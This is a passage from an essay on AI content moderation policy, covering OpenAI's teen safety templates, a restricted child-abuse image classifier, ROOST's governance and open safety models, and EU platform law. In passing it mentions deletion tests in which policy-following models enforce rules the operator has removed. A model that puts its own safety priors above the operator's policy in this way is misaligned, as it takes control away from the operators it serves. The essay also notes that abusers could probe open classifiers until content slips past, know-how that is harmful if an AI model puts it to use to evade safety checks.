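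The model's safety prior might flag the message anyway, but the deletion tests by Li and colleagues give little reason to rely on that. Forum members can report what the classifier misses, but in a private conversation with a chatbot, the child may be the only person there to report it.

So the additional risk comes more from operators who forget to prohibit abuse than from those who want to allow it. A ready-made policy that includes the essential rules would remove much of that risk for operators willing to use it.

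The words "AI-moderated" may also reassure users, though a service could truthfully use them if its policy banned only spam. Meta's first trial in New Mexico shows that false reassurance can do measurable harm. The judge told the jury to count the people under 18 in the state who had used the platform because they weren't properly informed of its risks, or who wouldn't have used it if they had been. The jury found 75,000 violations and imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, for a total of $375 million.

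An operator could make an equally empty promise with a fixed-taxonomy classifier by setting its threshold so high that it flagged almost nothing. But developers often publish their classifiers' categories, so a parent who knew which classifier a service used could at least look up what it was built to catch. If the service used a policy-following model instead, the parent could not learn the operator's rules from the model's name.

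Operators gain only a little new freedom to be permissive, but outsiders lose more because knowing which classifier a service uses no longer lets them infer even roughly what the service forbids.

### Whether publishing the policy would help

Meta's standards caused so much trouble because anyone could understand them, whereas a threshold of 0.97 in a configuration file would not have made the news. The policy an operator gives a model could be just as revealing, unless the operator permits something by leaving out a rule, because the text then has no damning sentence to quote.

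Willison (2025), a software developer who commented on the Reuters story, understood why Meta had kept its standards confidential but found it frustrating. He considered such documents some of the best available descriptions of how these systems can be expected to behave, and he wanted AI companies to be more open about them.

If Meta had published only the general policy Stone described, readers would have learned that the company prohibited sexualised role play with minors, but not that its trainers worked from a document that allowed some romantic conversations. With a policy-following model, the operator can publish the exact text the model receives. Publishing a shortened version would again leave the public with different rules from the ones in use, especially if it left out the exceptions.

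Open weights also make it easier to check whether an operator uses the policy it publishes. A member whose post was removed could run the same model, or ask someone with suitable hardware to do so, with the published policy and the post, and see whether it gave the same verdict. One mismatch would prove little, because a model's answers can vary and the operator may use another filter first, but dozens on the same subject would suggest that the operator was using a different policy. Nobody could do this with Meta's chatbots, because Meta had trained the rules into them.

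Publishing the rules would let spammers and abusers write posts that narrowly comply with them. They could even run the model at home and adjust a message until it passed. A support forum might reasonably want to keep its list of coded terms for drug sales private. An operator could withhold such lists and still publish its rules and exceptions, but it would then have to say that it had left something out.

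The New Mexico judge's findings on Meta's existing reports show how little publication can achieve. Meta publishes figures on how often content breaks its rules, but the judge found the reports hard to reach, and an expert witness testified that they measured the company's ability to detect problems, not how common the problems were. The judge ordered Meta to show a banner linking to its safety information at least once a week to users under 18 and at least once a month to adults. An operator's policy published at the bottom of a help page could be just as easy to overlook, and it wouldn't show how many harmful messages the model missed.

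The operator could instead show the full policy to outside researchers. The judge ordered Meta to keep its research library open and let university oversight boards, not Meta, decide who is qualified to use it. A three-person company could hardly run a research programme, but it could keep every dated version of its policy and hand them over when a regulator or court asked. That would take almost no work and would preserve evidence of what the company had permitted.

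## Two ways to keep a common minimum: teen safety templates and a restricted child-abuse classifier

Two OpenAI releases respond in opposite ways to the worry that operators who write their own rules will no longer share a minimum. In March 2026 OpenAI published ready-made policies on teenagers' safety, which any operator can edit or ignore. The three-person company that forgot to write a rule about age could have copied one of these. In November OpenAI released a classifier for images of child sexual abuse. Only organisations OpenAI has approved can use it, and they can't change what it looks for.

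### The teen safety policies

OpenAI released the policies on 24 March as prompts for gpt-oss-safeguard, though they also work with other reasoning models. Two non-profits advised on them: Common Sense Media, which rates media and technology for families, and everyone.ai, which studies how AI affects children. The policies cover six areas:

- graphic violence;
- graphic sexual content;
- harmful body ideals and behaviours;
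- dangerous activities and challenges;
- romantic or violent role play;
- age-restricted goods and services.

None of the six policies is devoted to suicide or self-harm. This gap is surprising because OpenAI had spent the previous year facing lawsuits from families of young people who died after long interactions with ChatGPT, as The Next Web's *OpenAI open-sources teen safety policies for developers* points out. OpenAI calls this an initial release and invites others to contribute more policies.

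everyone.ai has written a policy of its own about how a chatbot behaves, which deals with exclusivity and overreliance. A content policy would probably struggle with these risks. A chatbot that tells a lonely teenager "I'm always here for you" has said nothing wrong, but the same message every night for six months might help to keep the teenager away from other people. A model that judges one message at a time can't see that.

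OpenAI supplies each policy as a prompt in its own folder, with a matching file of test examples. According to OpenAI's *Teen Safety Policy Pack*, the model should reach its verdict using the labels and examples in the prompt. The operator decides what each label leads to, such as blocking a message or sending it to a person for review. OpenAI tells operators to adapt the prompt to their product and to rerun the test examples before deploying a changed version.

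Rules of this kind have to be very specific. Promptfoo's *Teen Safety Plugins*, a set of tests for chatbots, has sections on body ideals, dangerous content, role play and age-restricted goods, under the same names that OpenAI uses for these policies in its files. Promptfoo's wording shouldn't be taken for OpenAI's, but it shows where somebody writing such rules has to draw lines:

| Subject | A chatbot may give a teenager | A chatbot may not give a teenager |
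|---|---|---|
| Body ideals | Neutral calorie information for a nutrition class | Food described as something to "burn off"; tips for hiding an eating disorder |
| Dangerous content | A warning about infection from a home piercing | A list of tools for doing one |
| Role play | Advice about a crush; a villain's threats without physical contact | Romantic scenes in which the chatbot plays the teenager's partner |
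| Age-restricted goods | Help with giving up vaping | Code words for buying vapes, or ways around an age check |

For body ideals, Promptfoo also sets numerical limits. It treats a target below 1,800 calories a day, more than two hours of high-intensity exercise a day, or a loss of more than 1% of body weight a week as unsafe for anyone under 18. The bodybuilder who was eating 1,200 calories would break two of these limits, since going from 84 kg to 79 kg in three weeks is a loss of about 6%, or 2% a week. But the post doesn't give the writer's age, so a policy for teenagers might not apply. An operator who adopts such a policy also needs a way to tell which users are teenagers.

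### One reply, before and after an edit

Suppose an operator runs a coaching app for school athletes. A 16-year-old wrestler weighs 62 kg and practises with his team for two and a half hours a day. He asks how to reach a lower weight class, and the app's chatbot answers:

> Keep going to practice. If you eat 1,700 calories a day, you should be down to 61 kg in two weeks.

The operator checks replies against a short policy that uses Promptfoo's limits. Some coaches complain that the policy blocks ordinary advice, so the operator rewrites its exception for sport.

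| | Promptfoo's limits | After the operator's edit |
|---|---|---|
| Calories | Violates below 1,800 a day | Same |
| Exercise | Violates above 2 hours of high intensity a day | Same |
| Weight loss | Violates above 1% of body weight a week | Same |
| Exception | Practice with a team may exceed 2 hours, unless it involves crash dieting | None of these limits applies to plans for organised sport |
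| The reply above | 1 (calories) | 0 |
| The same reply with 900 calories | 1 (calories) | 0 |

The planned loss of 0.8% a week is within the limit, and the original exception allows the long practices. Only the calorie target breaks the policy, by 100 calories. The operator could reasonably think the rule too strict here, since the same calorie limit applies to teenagers of every size.

But the new exception also lets the chatbot tell a 16-year-old to live on 900 calories a day. All three limits are still in the policy, so someone skimming it would probably think it protected young athletes.

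Test examples like OpenAI's could catch this kind of mistake. Their labels follow the original policy, so if they included athletes on very low-calorie diets, a model using the edited policy would mislabel those examples. This would show a careless operator that the exception was too broad, but an operator who wanted the looser rule could ignore the result or skip the test.

### A default that anyone can change

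OpenAI calls its teen safety policies a starting point and says they don't reflect the full extent of its internal policies, so even an operator who copies every word gets less than OpenAI uses itself. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media said in OpenAI's announcement that the policies help set "a meaningful safety floor across the ecosystem" and that people could adapt and improve them because they are open source. But operators can also weaken them, so the floor isn't uniform and OpenAI's description is more accurate.

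The licence doesn't require operators to keep the text unchanged either. Apache 2.0 requires people who redistribute a changed file to say they changed it, but an operator who runs the edited policy on its own servers isn't redistributing anything, so it can delete the role-play rules without telling anyone.

OpenAI enforces a minimum on its hosted services. According to its *Combating online child sexual exploitation*, it prohibits much the same harms to teenagers on those services and bans developers who fail to remedy abuse. If the coaching app ran on OpenAI's servers, the operator could lose its account over the 900-calorie reply, whereas an operator running everything on its own machines would only have departed from a template.

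Defaults can still help well-meaning operators a lot. OpenAI says that even experienced teams often struggle to turn general safety goals into precise rules, because the work requires knowledge of both the subject and AI. This can lead to gaps, inconsistent enforcement or filters that block too much. Quire's *Part 1* describes how Zentropi, the company behind CoPE, helped write a policy on teenage self-harm. It likewise argues that automated moderation fails when nobody has written the policy for a machine to interpret. Zentropi and OpenAI both have products that benefit from this argument, but the wrestling example, in which one loosely worded exception undid three precise limits, suggests they are right.

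A template also makes it harder for an operator to be permissive by accident. Founders who start with the role-play policy have to remove or rewrite part of it before it allows romantic messages to 14-year-olds. That is a small obstacle to somebody determined, but the change would leave evidence if the operator keeps old versions. Anybody could compare the operator's policy with the published template and see which rules were missing.

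The test examples might be useful outside the company too. A school buying a tutoring app, for instance, could ask the operator to run its current policy on OpenAI's unchanged examples and share the score. A low score would give the school something specific to ask about, but it wouldn't prove the policy was bad, since the operator might have good reasons for departing from the template or might be using a weak model.

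All this depends on operators using the policies, and there is little public evidence that they do. ludovic-openai announced the release in *OpenAI's Teen Safety Policy Pack*, a post on the discussion board of the RMC, ROOST's community for open safety models. A copy of the post shows no replies, though operators could use the policies without commenting there. Promptfoo's matching category names suggest that people who write tests for chatbots know of OpenAI's categories, but they don't show that any forum or app has adopted the policies. Better evidence would be operators naming the template in their published rules, or researchers finding its wording in the policies operators use.

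### A classifier that operators have to apply for

OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* announced a new classifier for detecting images of child sexual abuse on 16 November 2026. Platforms already find known images by hash matching, which compares an upload's digital fingerprint with those of images that investigators have identified. That doesn't work for new photographs or newly made AI images, because no fingerprint of them exists yet. The classifier estimates from the picture itself how likely it is to show abuse, and separately indicates whether it may be AI-generated.

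OpenAI trained and evaluated the classifier with help from the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American non-profit that receives companies' reports of child-abuse material. The operator sends images to OpenAI's servers and gets back risk scores, which reviewers can use to decide what to look at first, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI steps up child safety with new image classifier and ChatGPT warnings*. The operator doesn't supply a policy because the definition of abuse is built in during training, as with the fixed-taxonomy classifiers that gpt-oss-safeguard was supposed to improve on.

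The classifier is free, but organisations have to apply for it. According to ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026), OpenAI approves only applicants who have a way to review flagged images and report them to NCMEC. ROOST's free software, Coop, provides both. UA.News' *OpenAI unveils tool to detect child sexual abuse material*, citing The Hill, reports that OpenAI's John Buckley said individual developers without training in this kind of review won't get the tool.

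OpenAI can set such conditions because it has not published the model's weights. If it had, a developer with no reviewers could have downloaded them. A licence could require users to review and report what they find, but OpenAI would be unable to refuse applicants or withdraw access. With the weights, abusers could also test altered images on their own computers until one escaped detection.

### How good the classifier is

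OpenAI tested the classifier on images users uploaded and estimated that it would flag 48% fewer than its existing tool while finding about as many that showed abuse. If the old tool flags 100 images, the new one flags 52 and catches roughly the same abuse, so an image it flags is almost twice as likely to show abuse (100/52 ≈ 1.9). This also means that at most about 52 of the old tool's 100 flags were correct. UA.News reports the 48% as a fall in false flags, which is a different quantity. If 20 of the 100 images showed abuse, false flags would have fallen from 80 to 32, or by 60%.

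Companies that tried the classifier early have also given figures, listed in Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026). Reviewers at fal, a company that hosts image-generating models, confirmed 72% of the classifier's high-confidence flags as new abuse material. At invideo AI, a video-making service, one flagged case in four led to a ban. SafetyKit found that the classifier caught 90% of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualise children. These results measure different things, so they can't be combined, and all come from OpenAI's partners.

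OpenAI has published a model card, which describes how it built and tested the classifier and where the classifier is weak. According to ROOST, this is the first model card for any classifier of its kind. OpenAI reports weaker results on images of the youngest children and for some demographic groups, and says it hasn't tested the classifier on video. It also explains why precision on test images can be very different from precision on a real platform.

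The difference comes from how rare the material is. A hypothetical classifier might catch 90% of abusive images and wrongly flag 1% of the rest. In a test set of 5,000 abusive and 5,000 innocent images, it would flag 4,500 correctly and 50 wrongly, a precision of 99%. On a platform where one upload in 10,000 is abusive, it would flag about 100 innocent images for every abusive one it found, so its precision would be below 1%. An operator who reported every flag automatically would accuse many innocent people, so OpenAI has good reason to insist on human review.

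Outsiders can hardly check any of these figures, because nobody can publish a test set of child abuse images and few people may lawfully hold one. Operators who use the classifier therefore have to trust OpenAI and its partners, whereas anyone can download and run the test examples for the teen policies. OpenAI has called for independent benchmarks, and ROOST has begun research on the accuracy of tools like the classifier.

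### What the conditions can and can't enforce

The access conditions impose duties that a template can't. An approved operator must have a place for reviewers to examine images and a channel for reporting them. It also can't edit the definition to exclude something its customers like to post.

An approved platform can still set the classifier's threshold so high that reviewers see almost nothing. Approval shows that a platform can review and report abuse, not that it keeps doing so. OpenAI could revoke access if a platform stopped, but this would be an awkward penalty because it would make the platform worse at finding abuse.

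The conditions also bind only those who apply. ROOST says a small group of companies makes the overwhelming majority of reports to child safety hotlines, while thousands of registered providers report too little or nothing. It believes many of these would do more if they had the tools. That may well be true, and a free classifier would help them. But a platform that doesn't want to find abuse can choose not to apply, and only the law could require it to look for abuse.

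Small communities may have trouble meeting the conditions even when they want to. Coop is free, but somebody still has to look at the images, and in a company of three people that might be one of the founders. Communities that can't meet the conditions have few alternatives. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind* mentions a hash-matching service from the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity. Small businesses can set it up with little technical skill, but it finds only known images. According to ROOST, the other free tools for finding new material also require a way to review and report it.

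### Matching the method to the harm

A fixed definition works best when operators have no good reason to disagree about it. Photographs of child abuse are unacceptable on any forum, but a school wrestling team and an eating-disorder recovery group need different rules on diet advice.

| Harm | Agreement on the definition | Fixed by law | Cost of errors | Method that suits it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
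| Photographs of child sexual abuse | Very wide | Largely | A miss leaves a child in danger; a false alarm can lead to a criminal accusation | Fixed classifier with human review |
| Alcohol or vapes for teenagers | Wide, apart from the age | Yes, but ages differ between countries | A miss may help a child buy them; a false alarm blocks a lawful question | Template with local ages |
| Diet and exercise advice for teenagers | Limited | Hardly | A miss may worsen an illness; a false alarm blocks useful advice | Template that each operator adapts |

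Some legal rules, such as those on age-restricted goods, don't call for a fixed classifier. A model trained on the American drinking age of 21 would wrongly flag a 19-year-old in Britain asking about beer, whereas an operator using a template could change the age limit.

The law isn't settled for all abuse images either. OpenAI's *Child Protection Blueprint* notes that many American statutes on this material were written before synthetic media existed, and it asks state legislatures to clarify that their laws cover AI-generated images. Until they do, OpenAI's training of the classifier partly determines which disputed images get flagged. Drawings are a harder case than photographs because countries differ on which drawings are illegal. An operator who disagrees with the classifier about a drawing can only have a reviewer overrule it, one image at a time.

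The risk of serious harm from errors is a stronger reason for human review than for a fixed definition. A wrong verdict about a suicidal teenager can be as grave as one about an image of suspected child abuse, but a support forum and a general chatbot may still need different rules on what people can say about suicide. An operator could write its own policy and also require a trained person to read every flagged message.

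The current arrangement seems to handle sexual role play with a child worse than any other harm. People condemn it almost as widely as they condemn abuse photographs, and only the edge cases need judgment (Promptfoo, for example, allows neutral teaching about consent). Yet the restricted classifier examines only images, so it can't detect a sexual message to a 14-year-old. For an operator running its own open models, OpenAI's safeguard against such messages is the role-play policy, which the operator can delete.

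## ROOST: what a shared open-source body can and cannot govern

OpenAI shares its teen safety policies through a public library run by ROOST, a non-profit, and ROOST's review software gives small platforms one way to qualify for the restricted child-abuse classifier. ROOST has money, well-known directors and tools that large platforms use. But it can't hold operators to a common minimum when each writes its own policy, because anyone can download its tools without agreeing to content rules, and it doesn't see the policies that operators run on their own machines.

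### Founders, money and directors

ROOST, an American public charity, grew out of Columbia University's Trust and Safety Tools Consortium and launched in February 2025 at the international AI Action Summit in Paris. Google, OpenAI, Discord and Roblox founded it. Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly* puts its funding at $27 million, while ROOST reported $28 million in initial funding. Its home page lists foundations, such as the Knight Foundation, as partners alongside the companies, but not how much each contributed.

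ROOST announced its first board in December 2025. By June 2026, ROOST's *Meet Our Team* listed ten directors, including the president of Mozilla, the head of the Kenyan-founded technology non-profit Ushahidi, and Audrey Tang. Two directors worked for founding companies. One was a child safety leader at Google. The other was Discord's chief legal officer, who co-chaired the board with a director from the Hewlett Foundation. ROOST later added three directors, including Maria Ressa, the journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate.

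A separate Technical Design Committee had eight members in June, three of them from Roblox, Discord and OpenAI. The Roblox engineer co-chaired it with ROOST's chief technology officer. The founding companies therefore had no majority on either body, though each had one of their employees as a co-chair.

### Osprey and Coop

ROOST's two main tools are used alongside a classifier. Osprey, which began as Discord's own software, is a rules engine that checks platform events, such as a new post or login, against conditions the operator writes. Coop is a review console where people look at flagged material and decide what to do with it.

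A game could use them together like this:

1. A policy-following model gives a chat message a score of 0.93 for harassment.
2. Osprey applies the operator's rule, which might hide any message that scores above 0.9 if the account is less than a day old.
3. Messages that score between 0.6 and 0.9 go to Coop, where a moderator reads them and makes a decision.

The written policy determines only part of the outcome here. If the operator raised the first threshold from 0.9 to 0.99, players would see more abuse even though the policy hadn't changed. Publishing the policy without the thresholds would not reveal that change.

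ROOST says that Bluesky, Discord and the messaging network Matrix use Osprey, and that the software processes more than 50 million events a day in production. ROOST's featured example of a Coop user is Kyodo, which has a small safety team. The evidence of adoption is therefore much stronger for Osprey than for Coop, and stronger for larger platforms than for the volunteer-run forums that ROOST also hopes to help.

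### What the Model Community accepts

Anyone can join the ROOST Model Community (RMC), but developers must meet ROOST's conditions to become partners. ROOST defines an open safety model as one that is free to access, runs on any platform and has had extra training for safety work. Partners also commit to publishing the weights, taking feedback from practitioners and keeping commercial and output restrictions out of their licences. In return, ROOST promotes the model and helps with documentation.

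The licence rule has practical reasons. A ban on commercial use would exclude most companies that run a game or a social network. A licence that limited how a platform used a classifier's outputs could interfere with reporting child abuse images, which the platform may have to do.

But the rule may also discourage one of the few limits a developer can keep on an open model. Chakrabarti and colleagues, who made the first CoPE, favoured licences that prohibit mass surveillance. OpenRAIL licences take this approach. They allow free use, including commercial use, except for a list of forbidden purposes, and anyone who passes the model on must include the list. A contractor who used a model to find critics of a government could break an OpenRAIL licence but would not break Apache 2.0, which has no such list.

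ROOST doesn't make clear whether it would count a ban on surveillance as an output restriction. On a strict reading it would, because surveillance uses the model's outputs. Such bans are hard to enforce, so a developer loses little by dropping one. Still, ROOST's clearest requirement for partners limits what their licences can forbid, so a binding minimum is unlikely to start with ROOST.

### How policies get in, and who decides

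ROOST calls its shared policies "policy packs". Besides OpenAI's teen policies, it hosts a pack from the Christchurch Call Foundation on terrorist and violent extremist content, which the foundation works to eliminate online. ROOST asks for more packs that are in other languages and reflect other norms. It also warns that packs differ in structure, so operators have to check that a pack suits their model.

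Anybody can propose a change to a ROOST project, but a maintainer, a person with authority over that project, must approve it. Regular contributors may become maintainers. They hold the role personally, so a company does not become a maintainer by default when its employee does. Other community members have no explicit permissions, though ROOST consults them in "discussions, vibe checks, and open meetings".

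ROOST's *Meetings* describes regular working groups that make decisions about Coop and Osprey. For the Model Community, it lists office hours every two weeks, where people can ask questions and get support. ROOST wrote the criteria for partner models and checks each model against them before adding it. It invites comments on the criteria, but the community doesn't vote on them.

This is a normal way to run open-source software, and a vote among whoever turned up might produce worse tools. But it falls short of ROOST's own description. In *ROOST Welcomes Inaugural Board of Directors to Guide Mission and Long-Term Governance*, François wrote that the safety communities who rely on the tools would govern them. At present they can advise, and a few of them can earn authority by doing a lot of work. Even if ROOST gave these communities a vote, the users whose posts the models classify would need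 some other way to be heard, because the communities consist mainly of people who run moderation.

### The models that joined in 2026

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard was the first model in the RMC. Several more followed in 2026, and only some of them let the operator write the rules. The last column below shows the memory needed to store each model's parameters, calculated at two bytes per parameter for the first three models and four for Roblox's. Running a model takes somewhat more memory.

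| Model | Whose rules it applies | Parameters | Memory for the parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoPE-B-A4B (Zentropi) | The operator's | 25 billion | 50 GB |
| Shieldstral (Mistral) | The operator's, one yes-or-no question at a time | 3 billion | 6 GB |
| PolicyLM-1.7B (Musubi) | The operator's, several categories at once | 1.7 billion | 3.4 GB |
| Voice safety classifier (Roblox) | Roblox's eight categories | 0.3 billion | 1.2 GB |

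CoPE-B-A4B joined in May as the successor to the first CoPE. It can take much longer policies, and like its predecessor it answers with a single 0 or 1. It uses only about 4 billion of its 25 billion parameters on any one piece of content, so it needs little computation, and ROOST found that it answered in well under a second on ordinary graphics processors. But all 25 billion parameters must be in memory, so this "low cost" model still needs a big machine unless the operator compresses it and accepts some risk to its accuracy.

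The text-only version has an Apache 2.0 licence. Operators who want the version that also handles images must get a commercial licence, according to Zentropi's *CoPE-B-A4B-MM*. In Zentropi's own tests, that version also did better on text, with precision averaging 83% across subjects against 74% for the free one, though the free one caught more of the violations. The free model's average F1 was 81%, only a point above the first CoPE's. So the main gains for an operator who doesn't pay are probably longer policies and lower running costs.

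Roblox's three models arrived in August and work quite differently. Its voice classifier scores audio segments of up to 15 seconds for harassment, profanity, "dating and romantic content" and five other categories, all defined by Roblox's policy. Roblox serves many children, so it has reason to flag flirting. A voice-chat service for adults could ignore the dating score, but its harassment score would still be based on Roblox's definition. Operators can therefore adopt another company's rules through ROOST's library, as well as find tools for applying their own.

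Roblox (2026) reports that version 3 of the voice model catches 61% of violations and wrongly flags 1% of acceptable speech. If one segment in 100 breaks the rules, the model wrongly flags 99 acceptable segments for every 61 violations it catches. These figures depend on the mix of languages in Roblox's own chats, so another service could get quite different results.

The second Roblox model detects when people ask for or share personal information. The third, Sentinel, looks for grooming by adding up weak signals across a user's recent messages. It compares the messages with two sets of examples, one of innocent conversations and one of messages removed for endangering children. Operators supply the examples from their own platform, which gives them some control over the standard without writing a policy. PocketGamer.biz's *Roblox open-sources three safety models through ROOST* repeats Roblox's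 claim that Sentinel helped it detect nearly 70% of its child-endangerment cases early.

Sentinel is also the best evidence that ROOST's community can change a tool. After community members gave feedback, Roblox made version 2.0 easier to install, added a way for operators to test it on their own labelled data, and let reviewers see why it had flagged a case. ROOST presents these changes as proof of what open-source safety work can do. They improve how the tool works but don't address what it should look for.

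### What a small platform can afford

PolicyLM joined on 6 October. It returns a score from 0 to 1 for each of the operator's categories, and the operator uses thresholds to turn the scores into verdicts. On the same day, ROOST and Musubi released a guide to choosing and combining open models. *Welcoming Musubi's PolicyLM, and a Guide to Choosing Open Safety Models* (Ponak, Hunsberger and Jonak, 2026) summarises the guide's advice as four questions: how accurate a model is on the operator's own policy, what it costs at the platform's scale, how fast it is, and how easily the operator can steer it when the policy changes.

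They warn against a model so slow or expensive that a platform can check only a fraction of its content. Models that write out their reasoning take seconds per message. Suppose a small game has a million chat messages a day and one graphics card that handles them one at a time:

| Set-up | Time per check | Messages checked in a day |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning model alone | 3 seconds | 28,800, or about 3% |
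| Fast model alone | 0.05 seconds | All of them |

The second speed matches the upper end of Musubi's claim for PolicyLM. Processing messages in batches would help both models. The guide also covers "cascades", in which a small model checks everything and passes doubtful cases to a larger one. If the fast model sent 2% of the messages to the reasoning model, the reasoning model would need 16 hours and 40 minutes a day to check them, so it could keep up if it had its own card.

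The drawback of a cascade is missed violations. If the small model forwards 90% of violations and the large model catches 90% of those, together they catch 81%. According to the guide, a single model is sometimes the better choice.

Both set-ups also depend on the small model following the operator's policy well. ROOST calls it an open question how far any such model follows that policy instead of its safety priors. For example, ROOST found that Shieldstral did better with detailed policies than with terse ones.

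The models are free, but running them can take engineering work that few small forums have the staff to do. In 2026, engineers at the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, wanted to try CoPE-B-A4B, but their usual software for serving models didn't support it yet. They built a server with other software and ran the model experimentally on a powerful data-centre processor, according to Wikimedia Phabricator, the foundation's public task tracker.

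PolicyLM and Shieldstral are much more realistic for them. Shieldstral runs on one consumer graphics card, or without a graphics card if traffic is low. A small forum still might not save money this way, since OpenAI's Decisions API would check a million short posts for about $70. The better reason to run an open model is that no company can change it, withdraw it or read the posts.

ROOST published its October guide to choosing models jointly with Musubi, which makes one of them, to mark that model's launch. Musubi knows a lot about live chat, and its involvement doesn't make the advice wrong, but operators should treat the guide as informed advice from a supplier and test the models on their own policies.

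### Hugging Face's six demands

Five days after OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, Hugging Face's *Toward Community-Governed Safety* (2025) welcomed the model and listed six things that open safety still needed. The demands were addressed to the field as a whole, and Hugging Face mentioned ROOST as a partner. They are still a useful test, because ROOST is the organisation best placed to meet them. A year later its record was mixed:

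| Hugging Face's demand | What ROOST had by November 2026 | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Open benchmarks made with researchers and communities | One from Roblox, and new research on child-abuse detection | Partly |
| Shared taxonomies of risk and well-being | Policy packs with no common structure | Hardly |
| Evaluations that include social and relational harms | Tools for grooming and suicide risk, but apparently no evaluation framework | Hardly |
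| Governance by more than companies | A mixed board, with communities as advisers | Partly |
| Public registries of safeguards that communities develop | A public library, filled mostly by companies | Partly |
| Testing open to more than experts | A hackathon and a workshop, mainly for practitioners | Partly |

The lack of reliable benchmarks is the most serious gap, because without them operators can't tell which model to trust. ROOST admitted in May 2026 that none existed, and said policy-following models made the problem harder. A benchmark for these models has to test many policies, including ones the benchmark's makers dislike.

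Roblox's benchmark for personal information has Roblox's own policy built into it. The question "What school do you go to?" contains no personal information, but Roblox wants its classifier to catch it, because a stranger who asks a child this may be dangerous. On a forum for university applicants, the same question is small talk. In Roblox's published results, its classifier scored 88.8% on the company's own chat dataset and Shieldstral scored 57.8%. Roblox's classifier also won on two datasets from elsewhere, so the use of Roblox's own data doesn't fully explain its lead. But a developer who tuned a model to do well on Roblox's benchmark would be tuning it towards Roblox's rules.

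Operators can share a taxonomy and still set their own rules. Two forums could use the same definition of "low-calorie diet" but disagree about whether to allow posts on it. Common definitions would let a parent or researcher compare the two policies line by line. ROOST's packs can't yet support this because they are organised differently.

ROOST has made more progress on testing. It scheduled a workshop with Musubi for 27 October, called "Does a Model Follow Your Rules?", where people could bring a policy they worked with and run it on several RMC models. This is close to what Hugging Face asked for, and the findings were to be shared with the community. But the people most likely to attend were those who write and enforce policies. Hugging Face also wanted a continuing process, while the workshop and the earlier hackathon were single events.

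### How independent ROOST is

Hugging Face's call for governance "beyond corporate stewardship" raises the worry that ROOST may not be independent of its founding companies, which supply several of its models and tools and have employees on its board and technical committee. Few people seem to have criticised ROOST publicly for this, perhaps because most of the organisations that know its work well are also its partners. When François introduced the first board, she said in general terms that the directors would protect ROOST's independence and keep its tools in the public interest.

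The board's membership gives that answer some support, since most directors come from outside the founding companies. So do the licences, which would let anyone keep using and improving the published software and models if the companies lost interest. Losing the funding for updates would still matter a great deal for security.

The companies' influence is more likely to show in what ROOST chooses to work on. Roblox's *How Becoming a Founding Partner of a New Open-Source Initiative Is Key* (2025) describes the company's membership as a way to expand its leadership in safety technology. That is a normal business motive, and it has produced free tools. It gives a company good reason to contribute models but little reason to pay for research that makes those models look bad.

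Whether ROOST publishes unwelcome results about its founders' products would be a better test of its independence than its list of directors. For example, it could run the deletion test on gpt-oss-safeguard and report how often the model enforces rules that an operator has removed. ROOST has already said that the question is open for every model of this kind, which includes OpenAI's. It has also begun independent research on the accuracy of child-abuse detection tools, a field in which several of its partners have products. The results, and whether ROOST names the tools that perform badly, will be better evidence of its independence than any statement.

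### Where ROOST's authority ends

ROOST can influence operators mainly through defaults. A forum owner with no time to write rules may copy whichever pack comes first, so ROOST affects the rules on that forum by deciding what to host and how to present it. Defaults can also come from the model itself. Baseten, a company that hosts Musubi's smaller PolicyLM-1B, says on its *PolicyLM-1B* page that the model scores text against a fixed list of harms from Nvidia unless the operator supplies other categories. An operator who supplies none may not know that the categories are Nvidia's.

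Nothing comparable holds back an operator who wants worse rules. If the three-person chatbot company deleted the ban on romantic role play from OpenAI's teen policies, ROOST could at most refuse to host the edited pack and bar the company from its events. The company could keep using the pack, CoPE-B-A4B, Osprey and Coop, because their open-source licences don't depend on ROOST's approval.

ROOST doesn't claim the power to stop this. It describes operators' control over their own definitions of harm as an advantage, which it is for the eating-disorder forum. A body that checked every operator's policy would need staff, access to private rules and an agreed standard to check them against. It would look much more like a regulator, and many small communities would probably avoid it.

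ROOST has more leverage over developers because they already accept licence conditions in exchange for promotion and feedback. It could also require each partner to test its model with permissive policies and publish the results for every kind of harm.

Even this leverage is limited, because developers can publish their models without ROOST. People had downloaded Roblox's voice classifier more than 70,000 times by June 2026, two months before it joined the RMC. If ROOST made its conditions too demanding, a developer could leave the model on Hugging Face, where operators would still find it.

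## European, British and American law: who answers for an operator's policy

A regulator or court can sometimes stop an operator from using a bad policy, though ROOST can't. In the European Union, Britain and the United States, the law puts most duties on whoever runs the service, whatever software it uses. The developer of an open model is much harder to hold responsible.

Suppose two people run a forum about self-harm. It has 8,000 members across the EU, Britain and the US, earns €20,000 a year from advertising and doesn't check ages. The owners believe that people who hurt themselves need somewhere to talk frankly, so the policy they give gpt-oss-safeguard forbids spam and insults but allows detailed discussion of methods. One member describes how she used to hurt herself and how she stopped. Another gives a newcomer step-by-step instructions for self-harm. Under this policy, the correct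 verdict on both posts is 0, meaning no violation.

### The European Union's rules on platforms

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022), or DSA, has no list of harmful content that platforms must ban. What counts as illegal depends on other EU laws and on each member state. The DSA mainly regulates procedure, and larger services have more duties:

| Service | Main duties |
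|---|---|
| Any host of users' posts, however small | Publish its moderation rules and its use of automated tools; apply the rules with regard for fundamental rights; accept reports of illegal content; give reasons for restrictions; tell the authorities about suspected crimes that threaten life or safety |
| Platforms too big to count as small firms (roughly, 50 staff or €10 million in turnover) | Also offer free appeals, take part in out-of-court settlement of disputes and protect minors |
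| Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU | Also assess and reduce systemic risks, including risks to health, children and free expression, and pay for a yearly independent audit |

The self-harm forum has only the duties in the first row. It has to explain why it removes a post, but not why it leaves one up. The DSA's duty to protect minors doesn't apply to it.

Whether the instructions are illegal depends on the country. French criminal law forbids promoting methods of suicide, but the EU has no common offence of encouraging self-harm. If the post is clearly illegal and somebody reports it properly, the owners must remove it quickly or risk losing the DSA's protection from liability for what members write. A national regulator can order them to comply and, in extreme cases involving a crime that threatens somebody's life or safety, ask a court to temporarily restrict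 access to the site.

### What the AI Act requires of developers and operators

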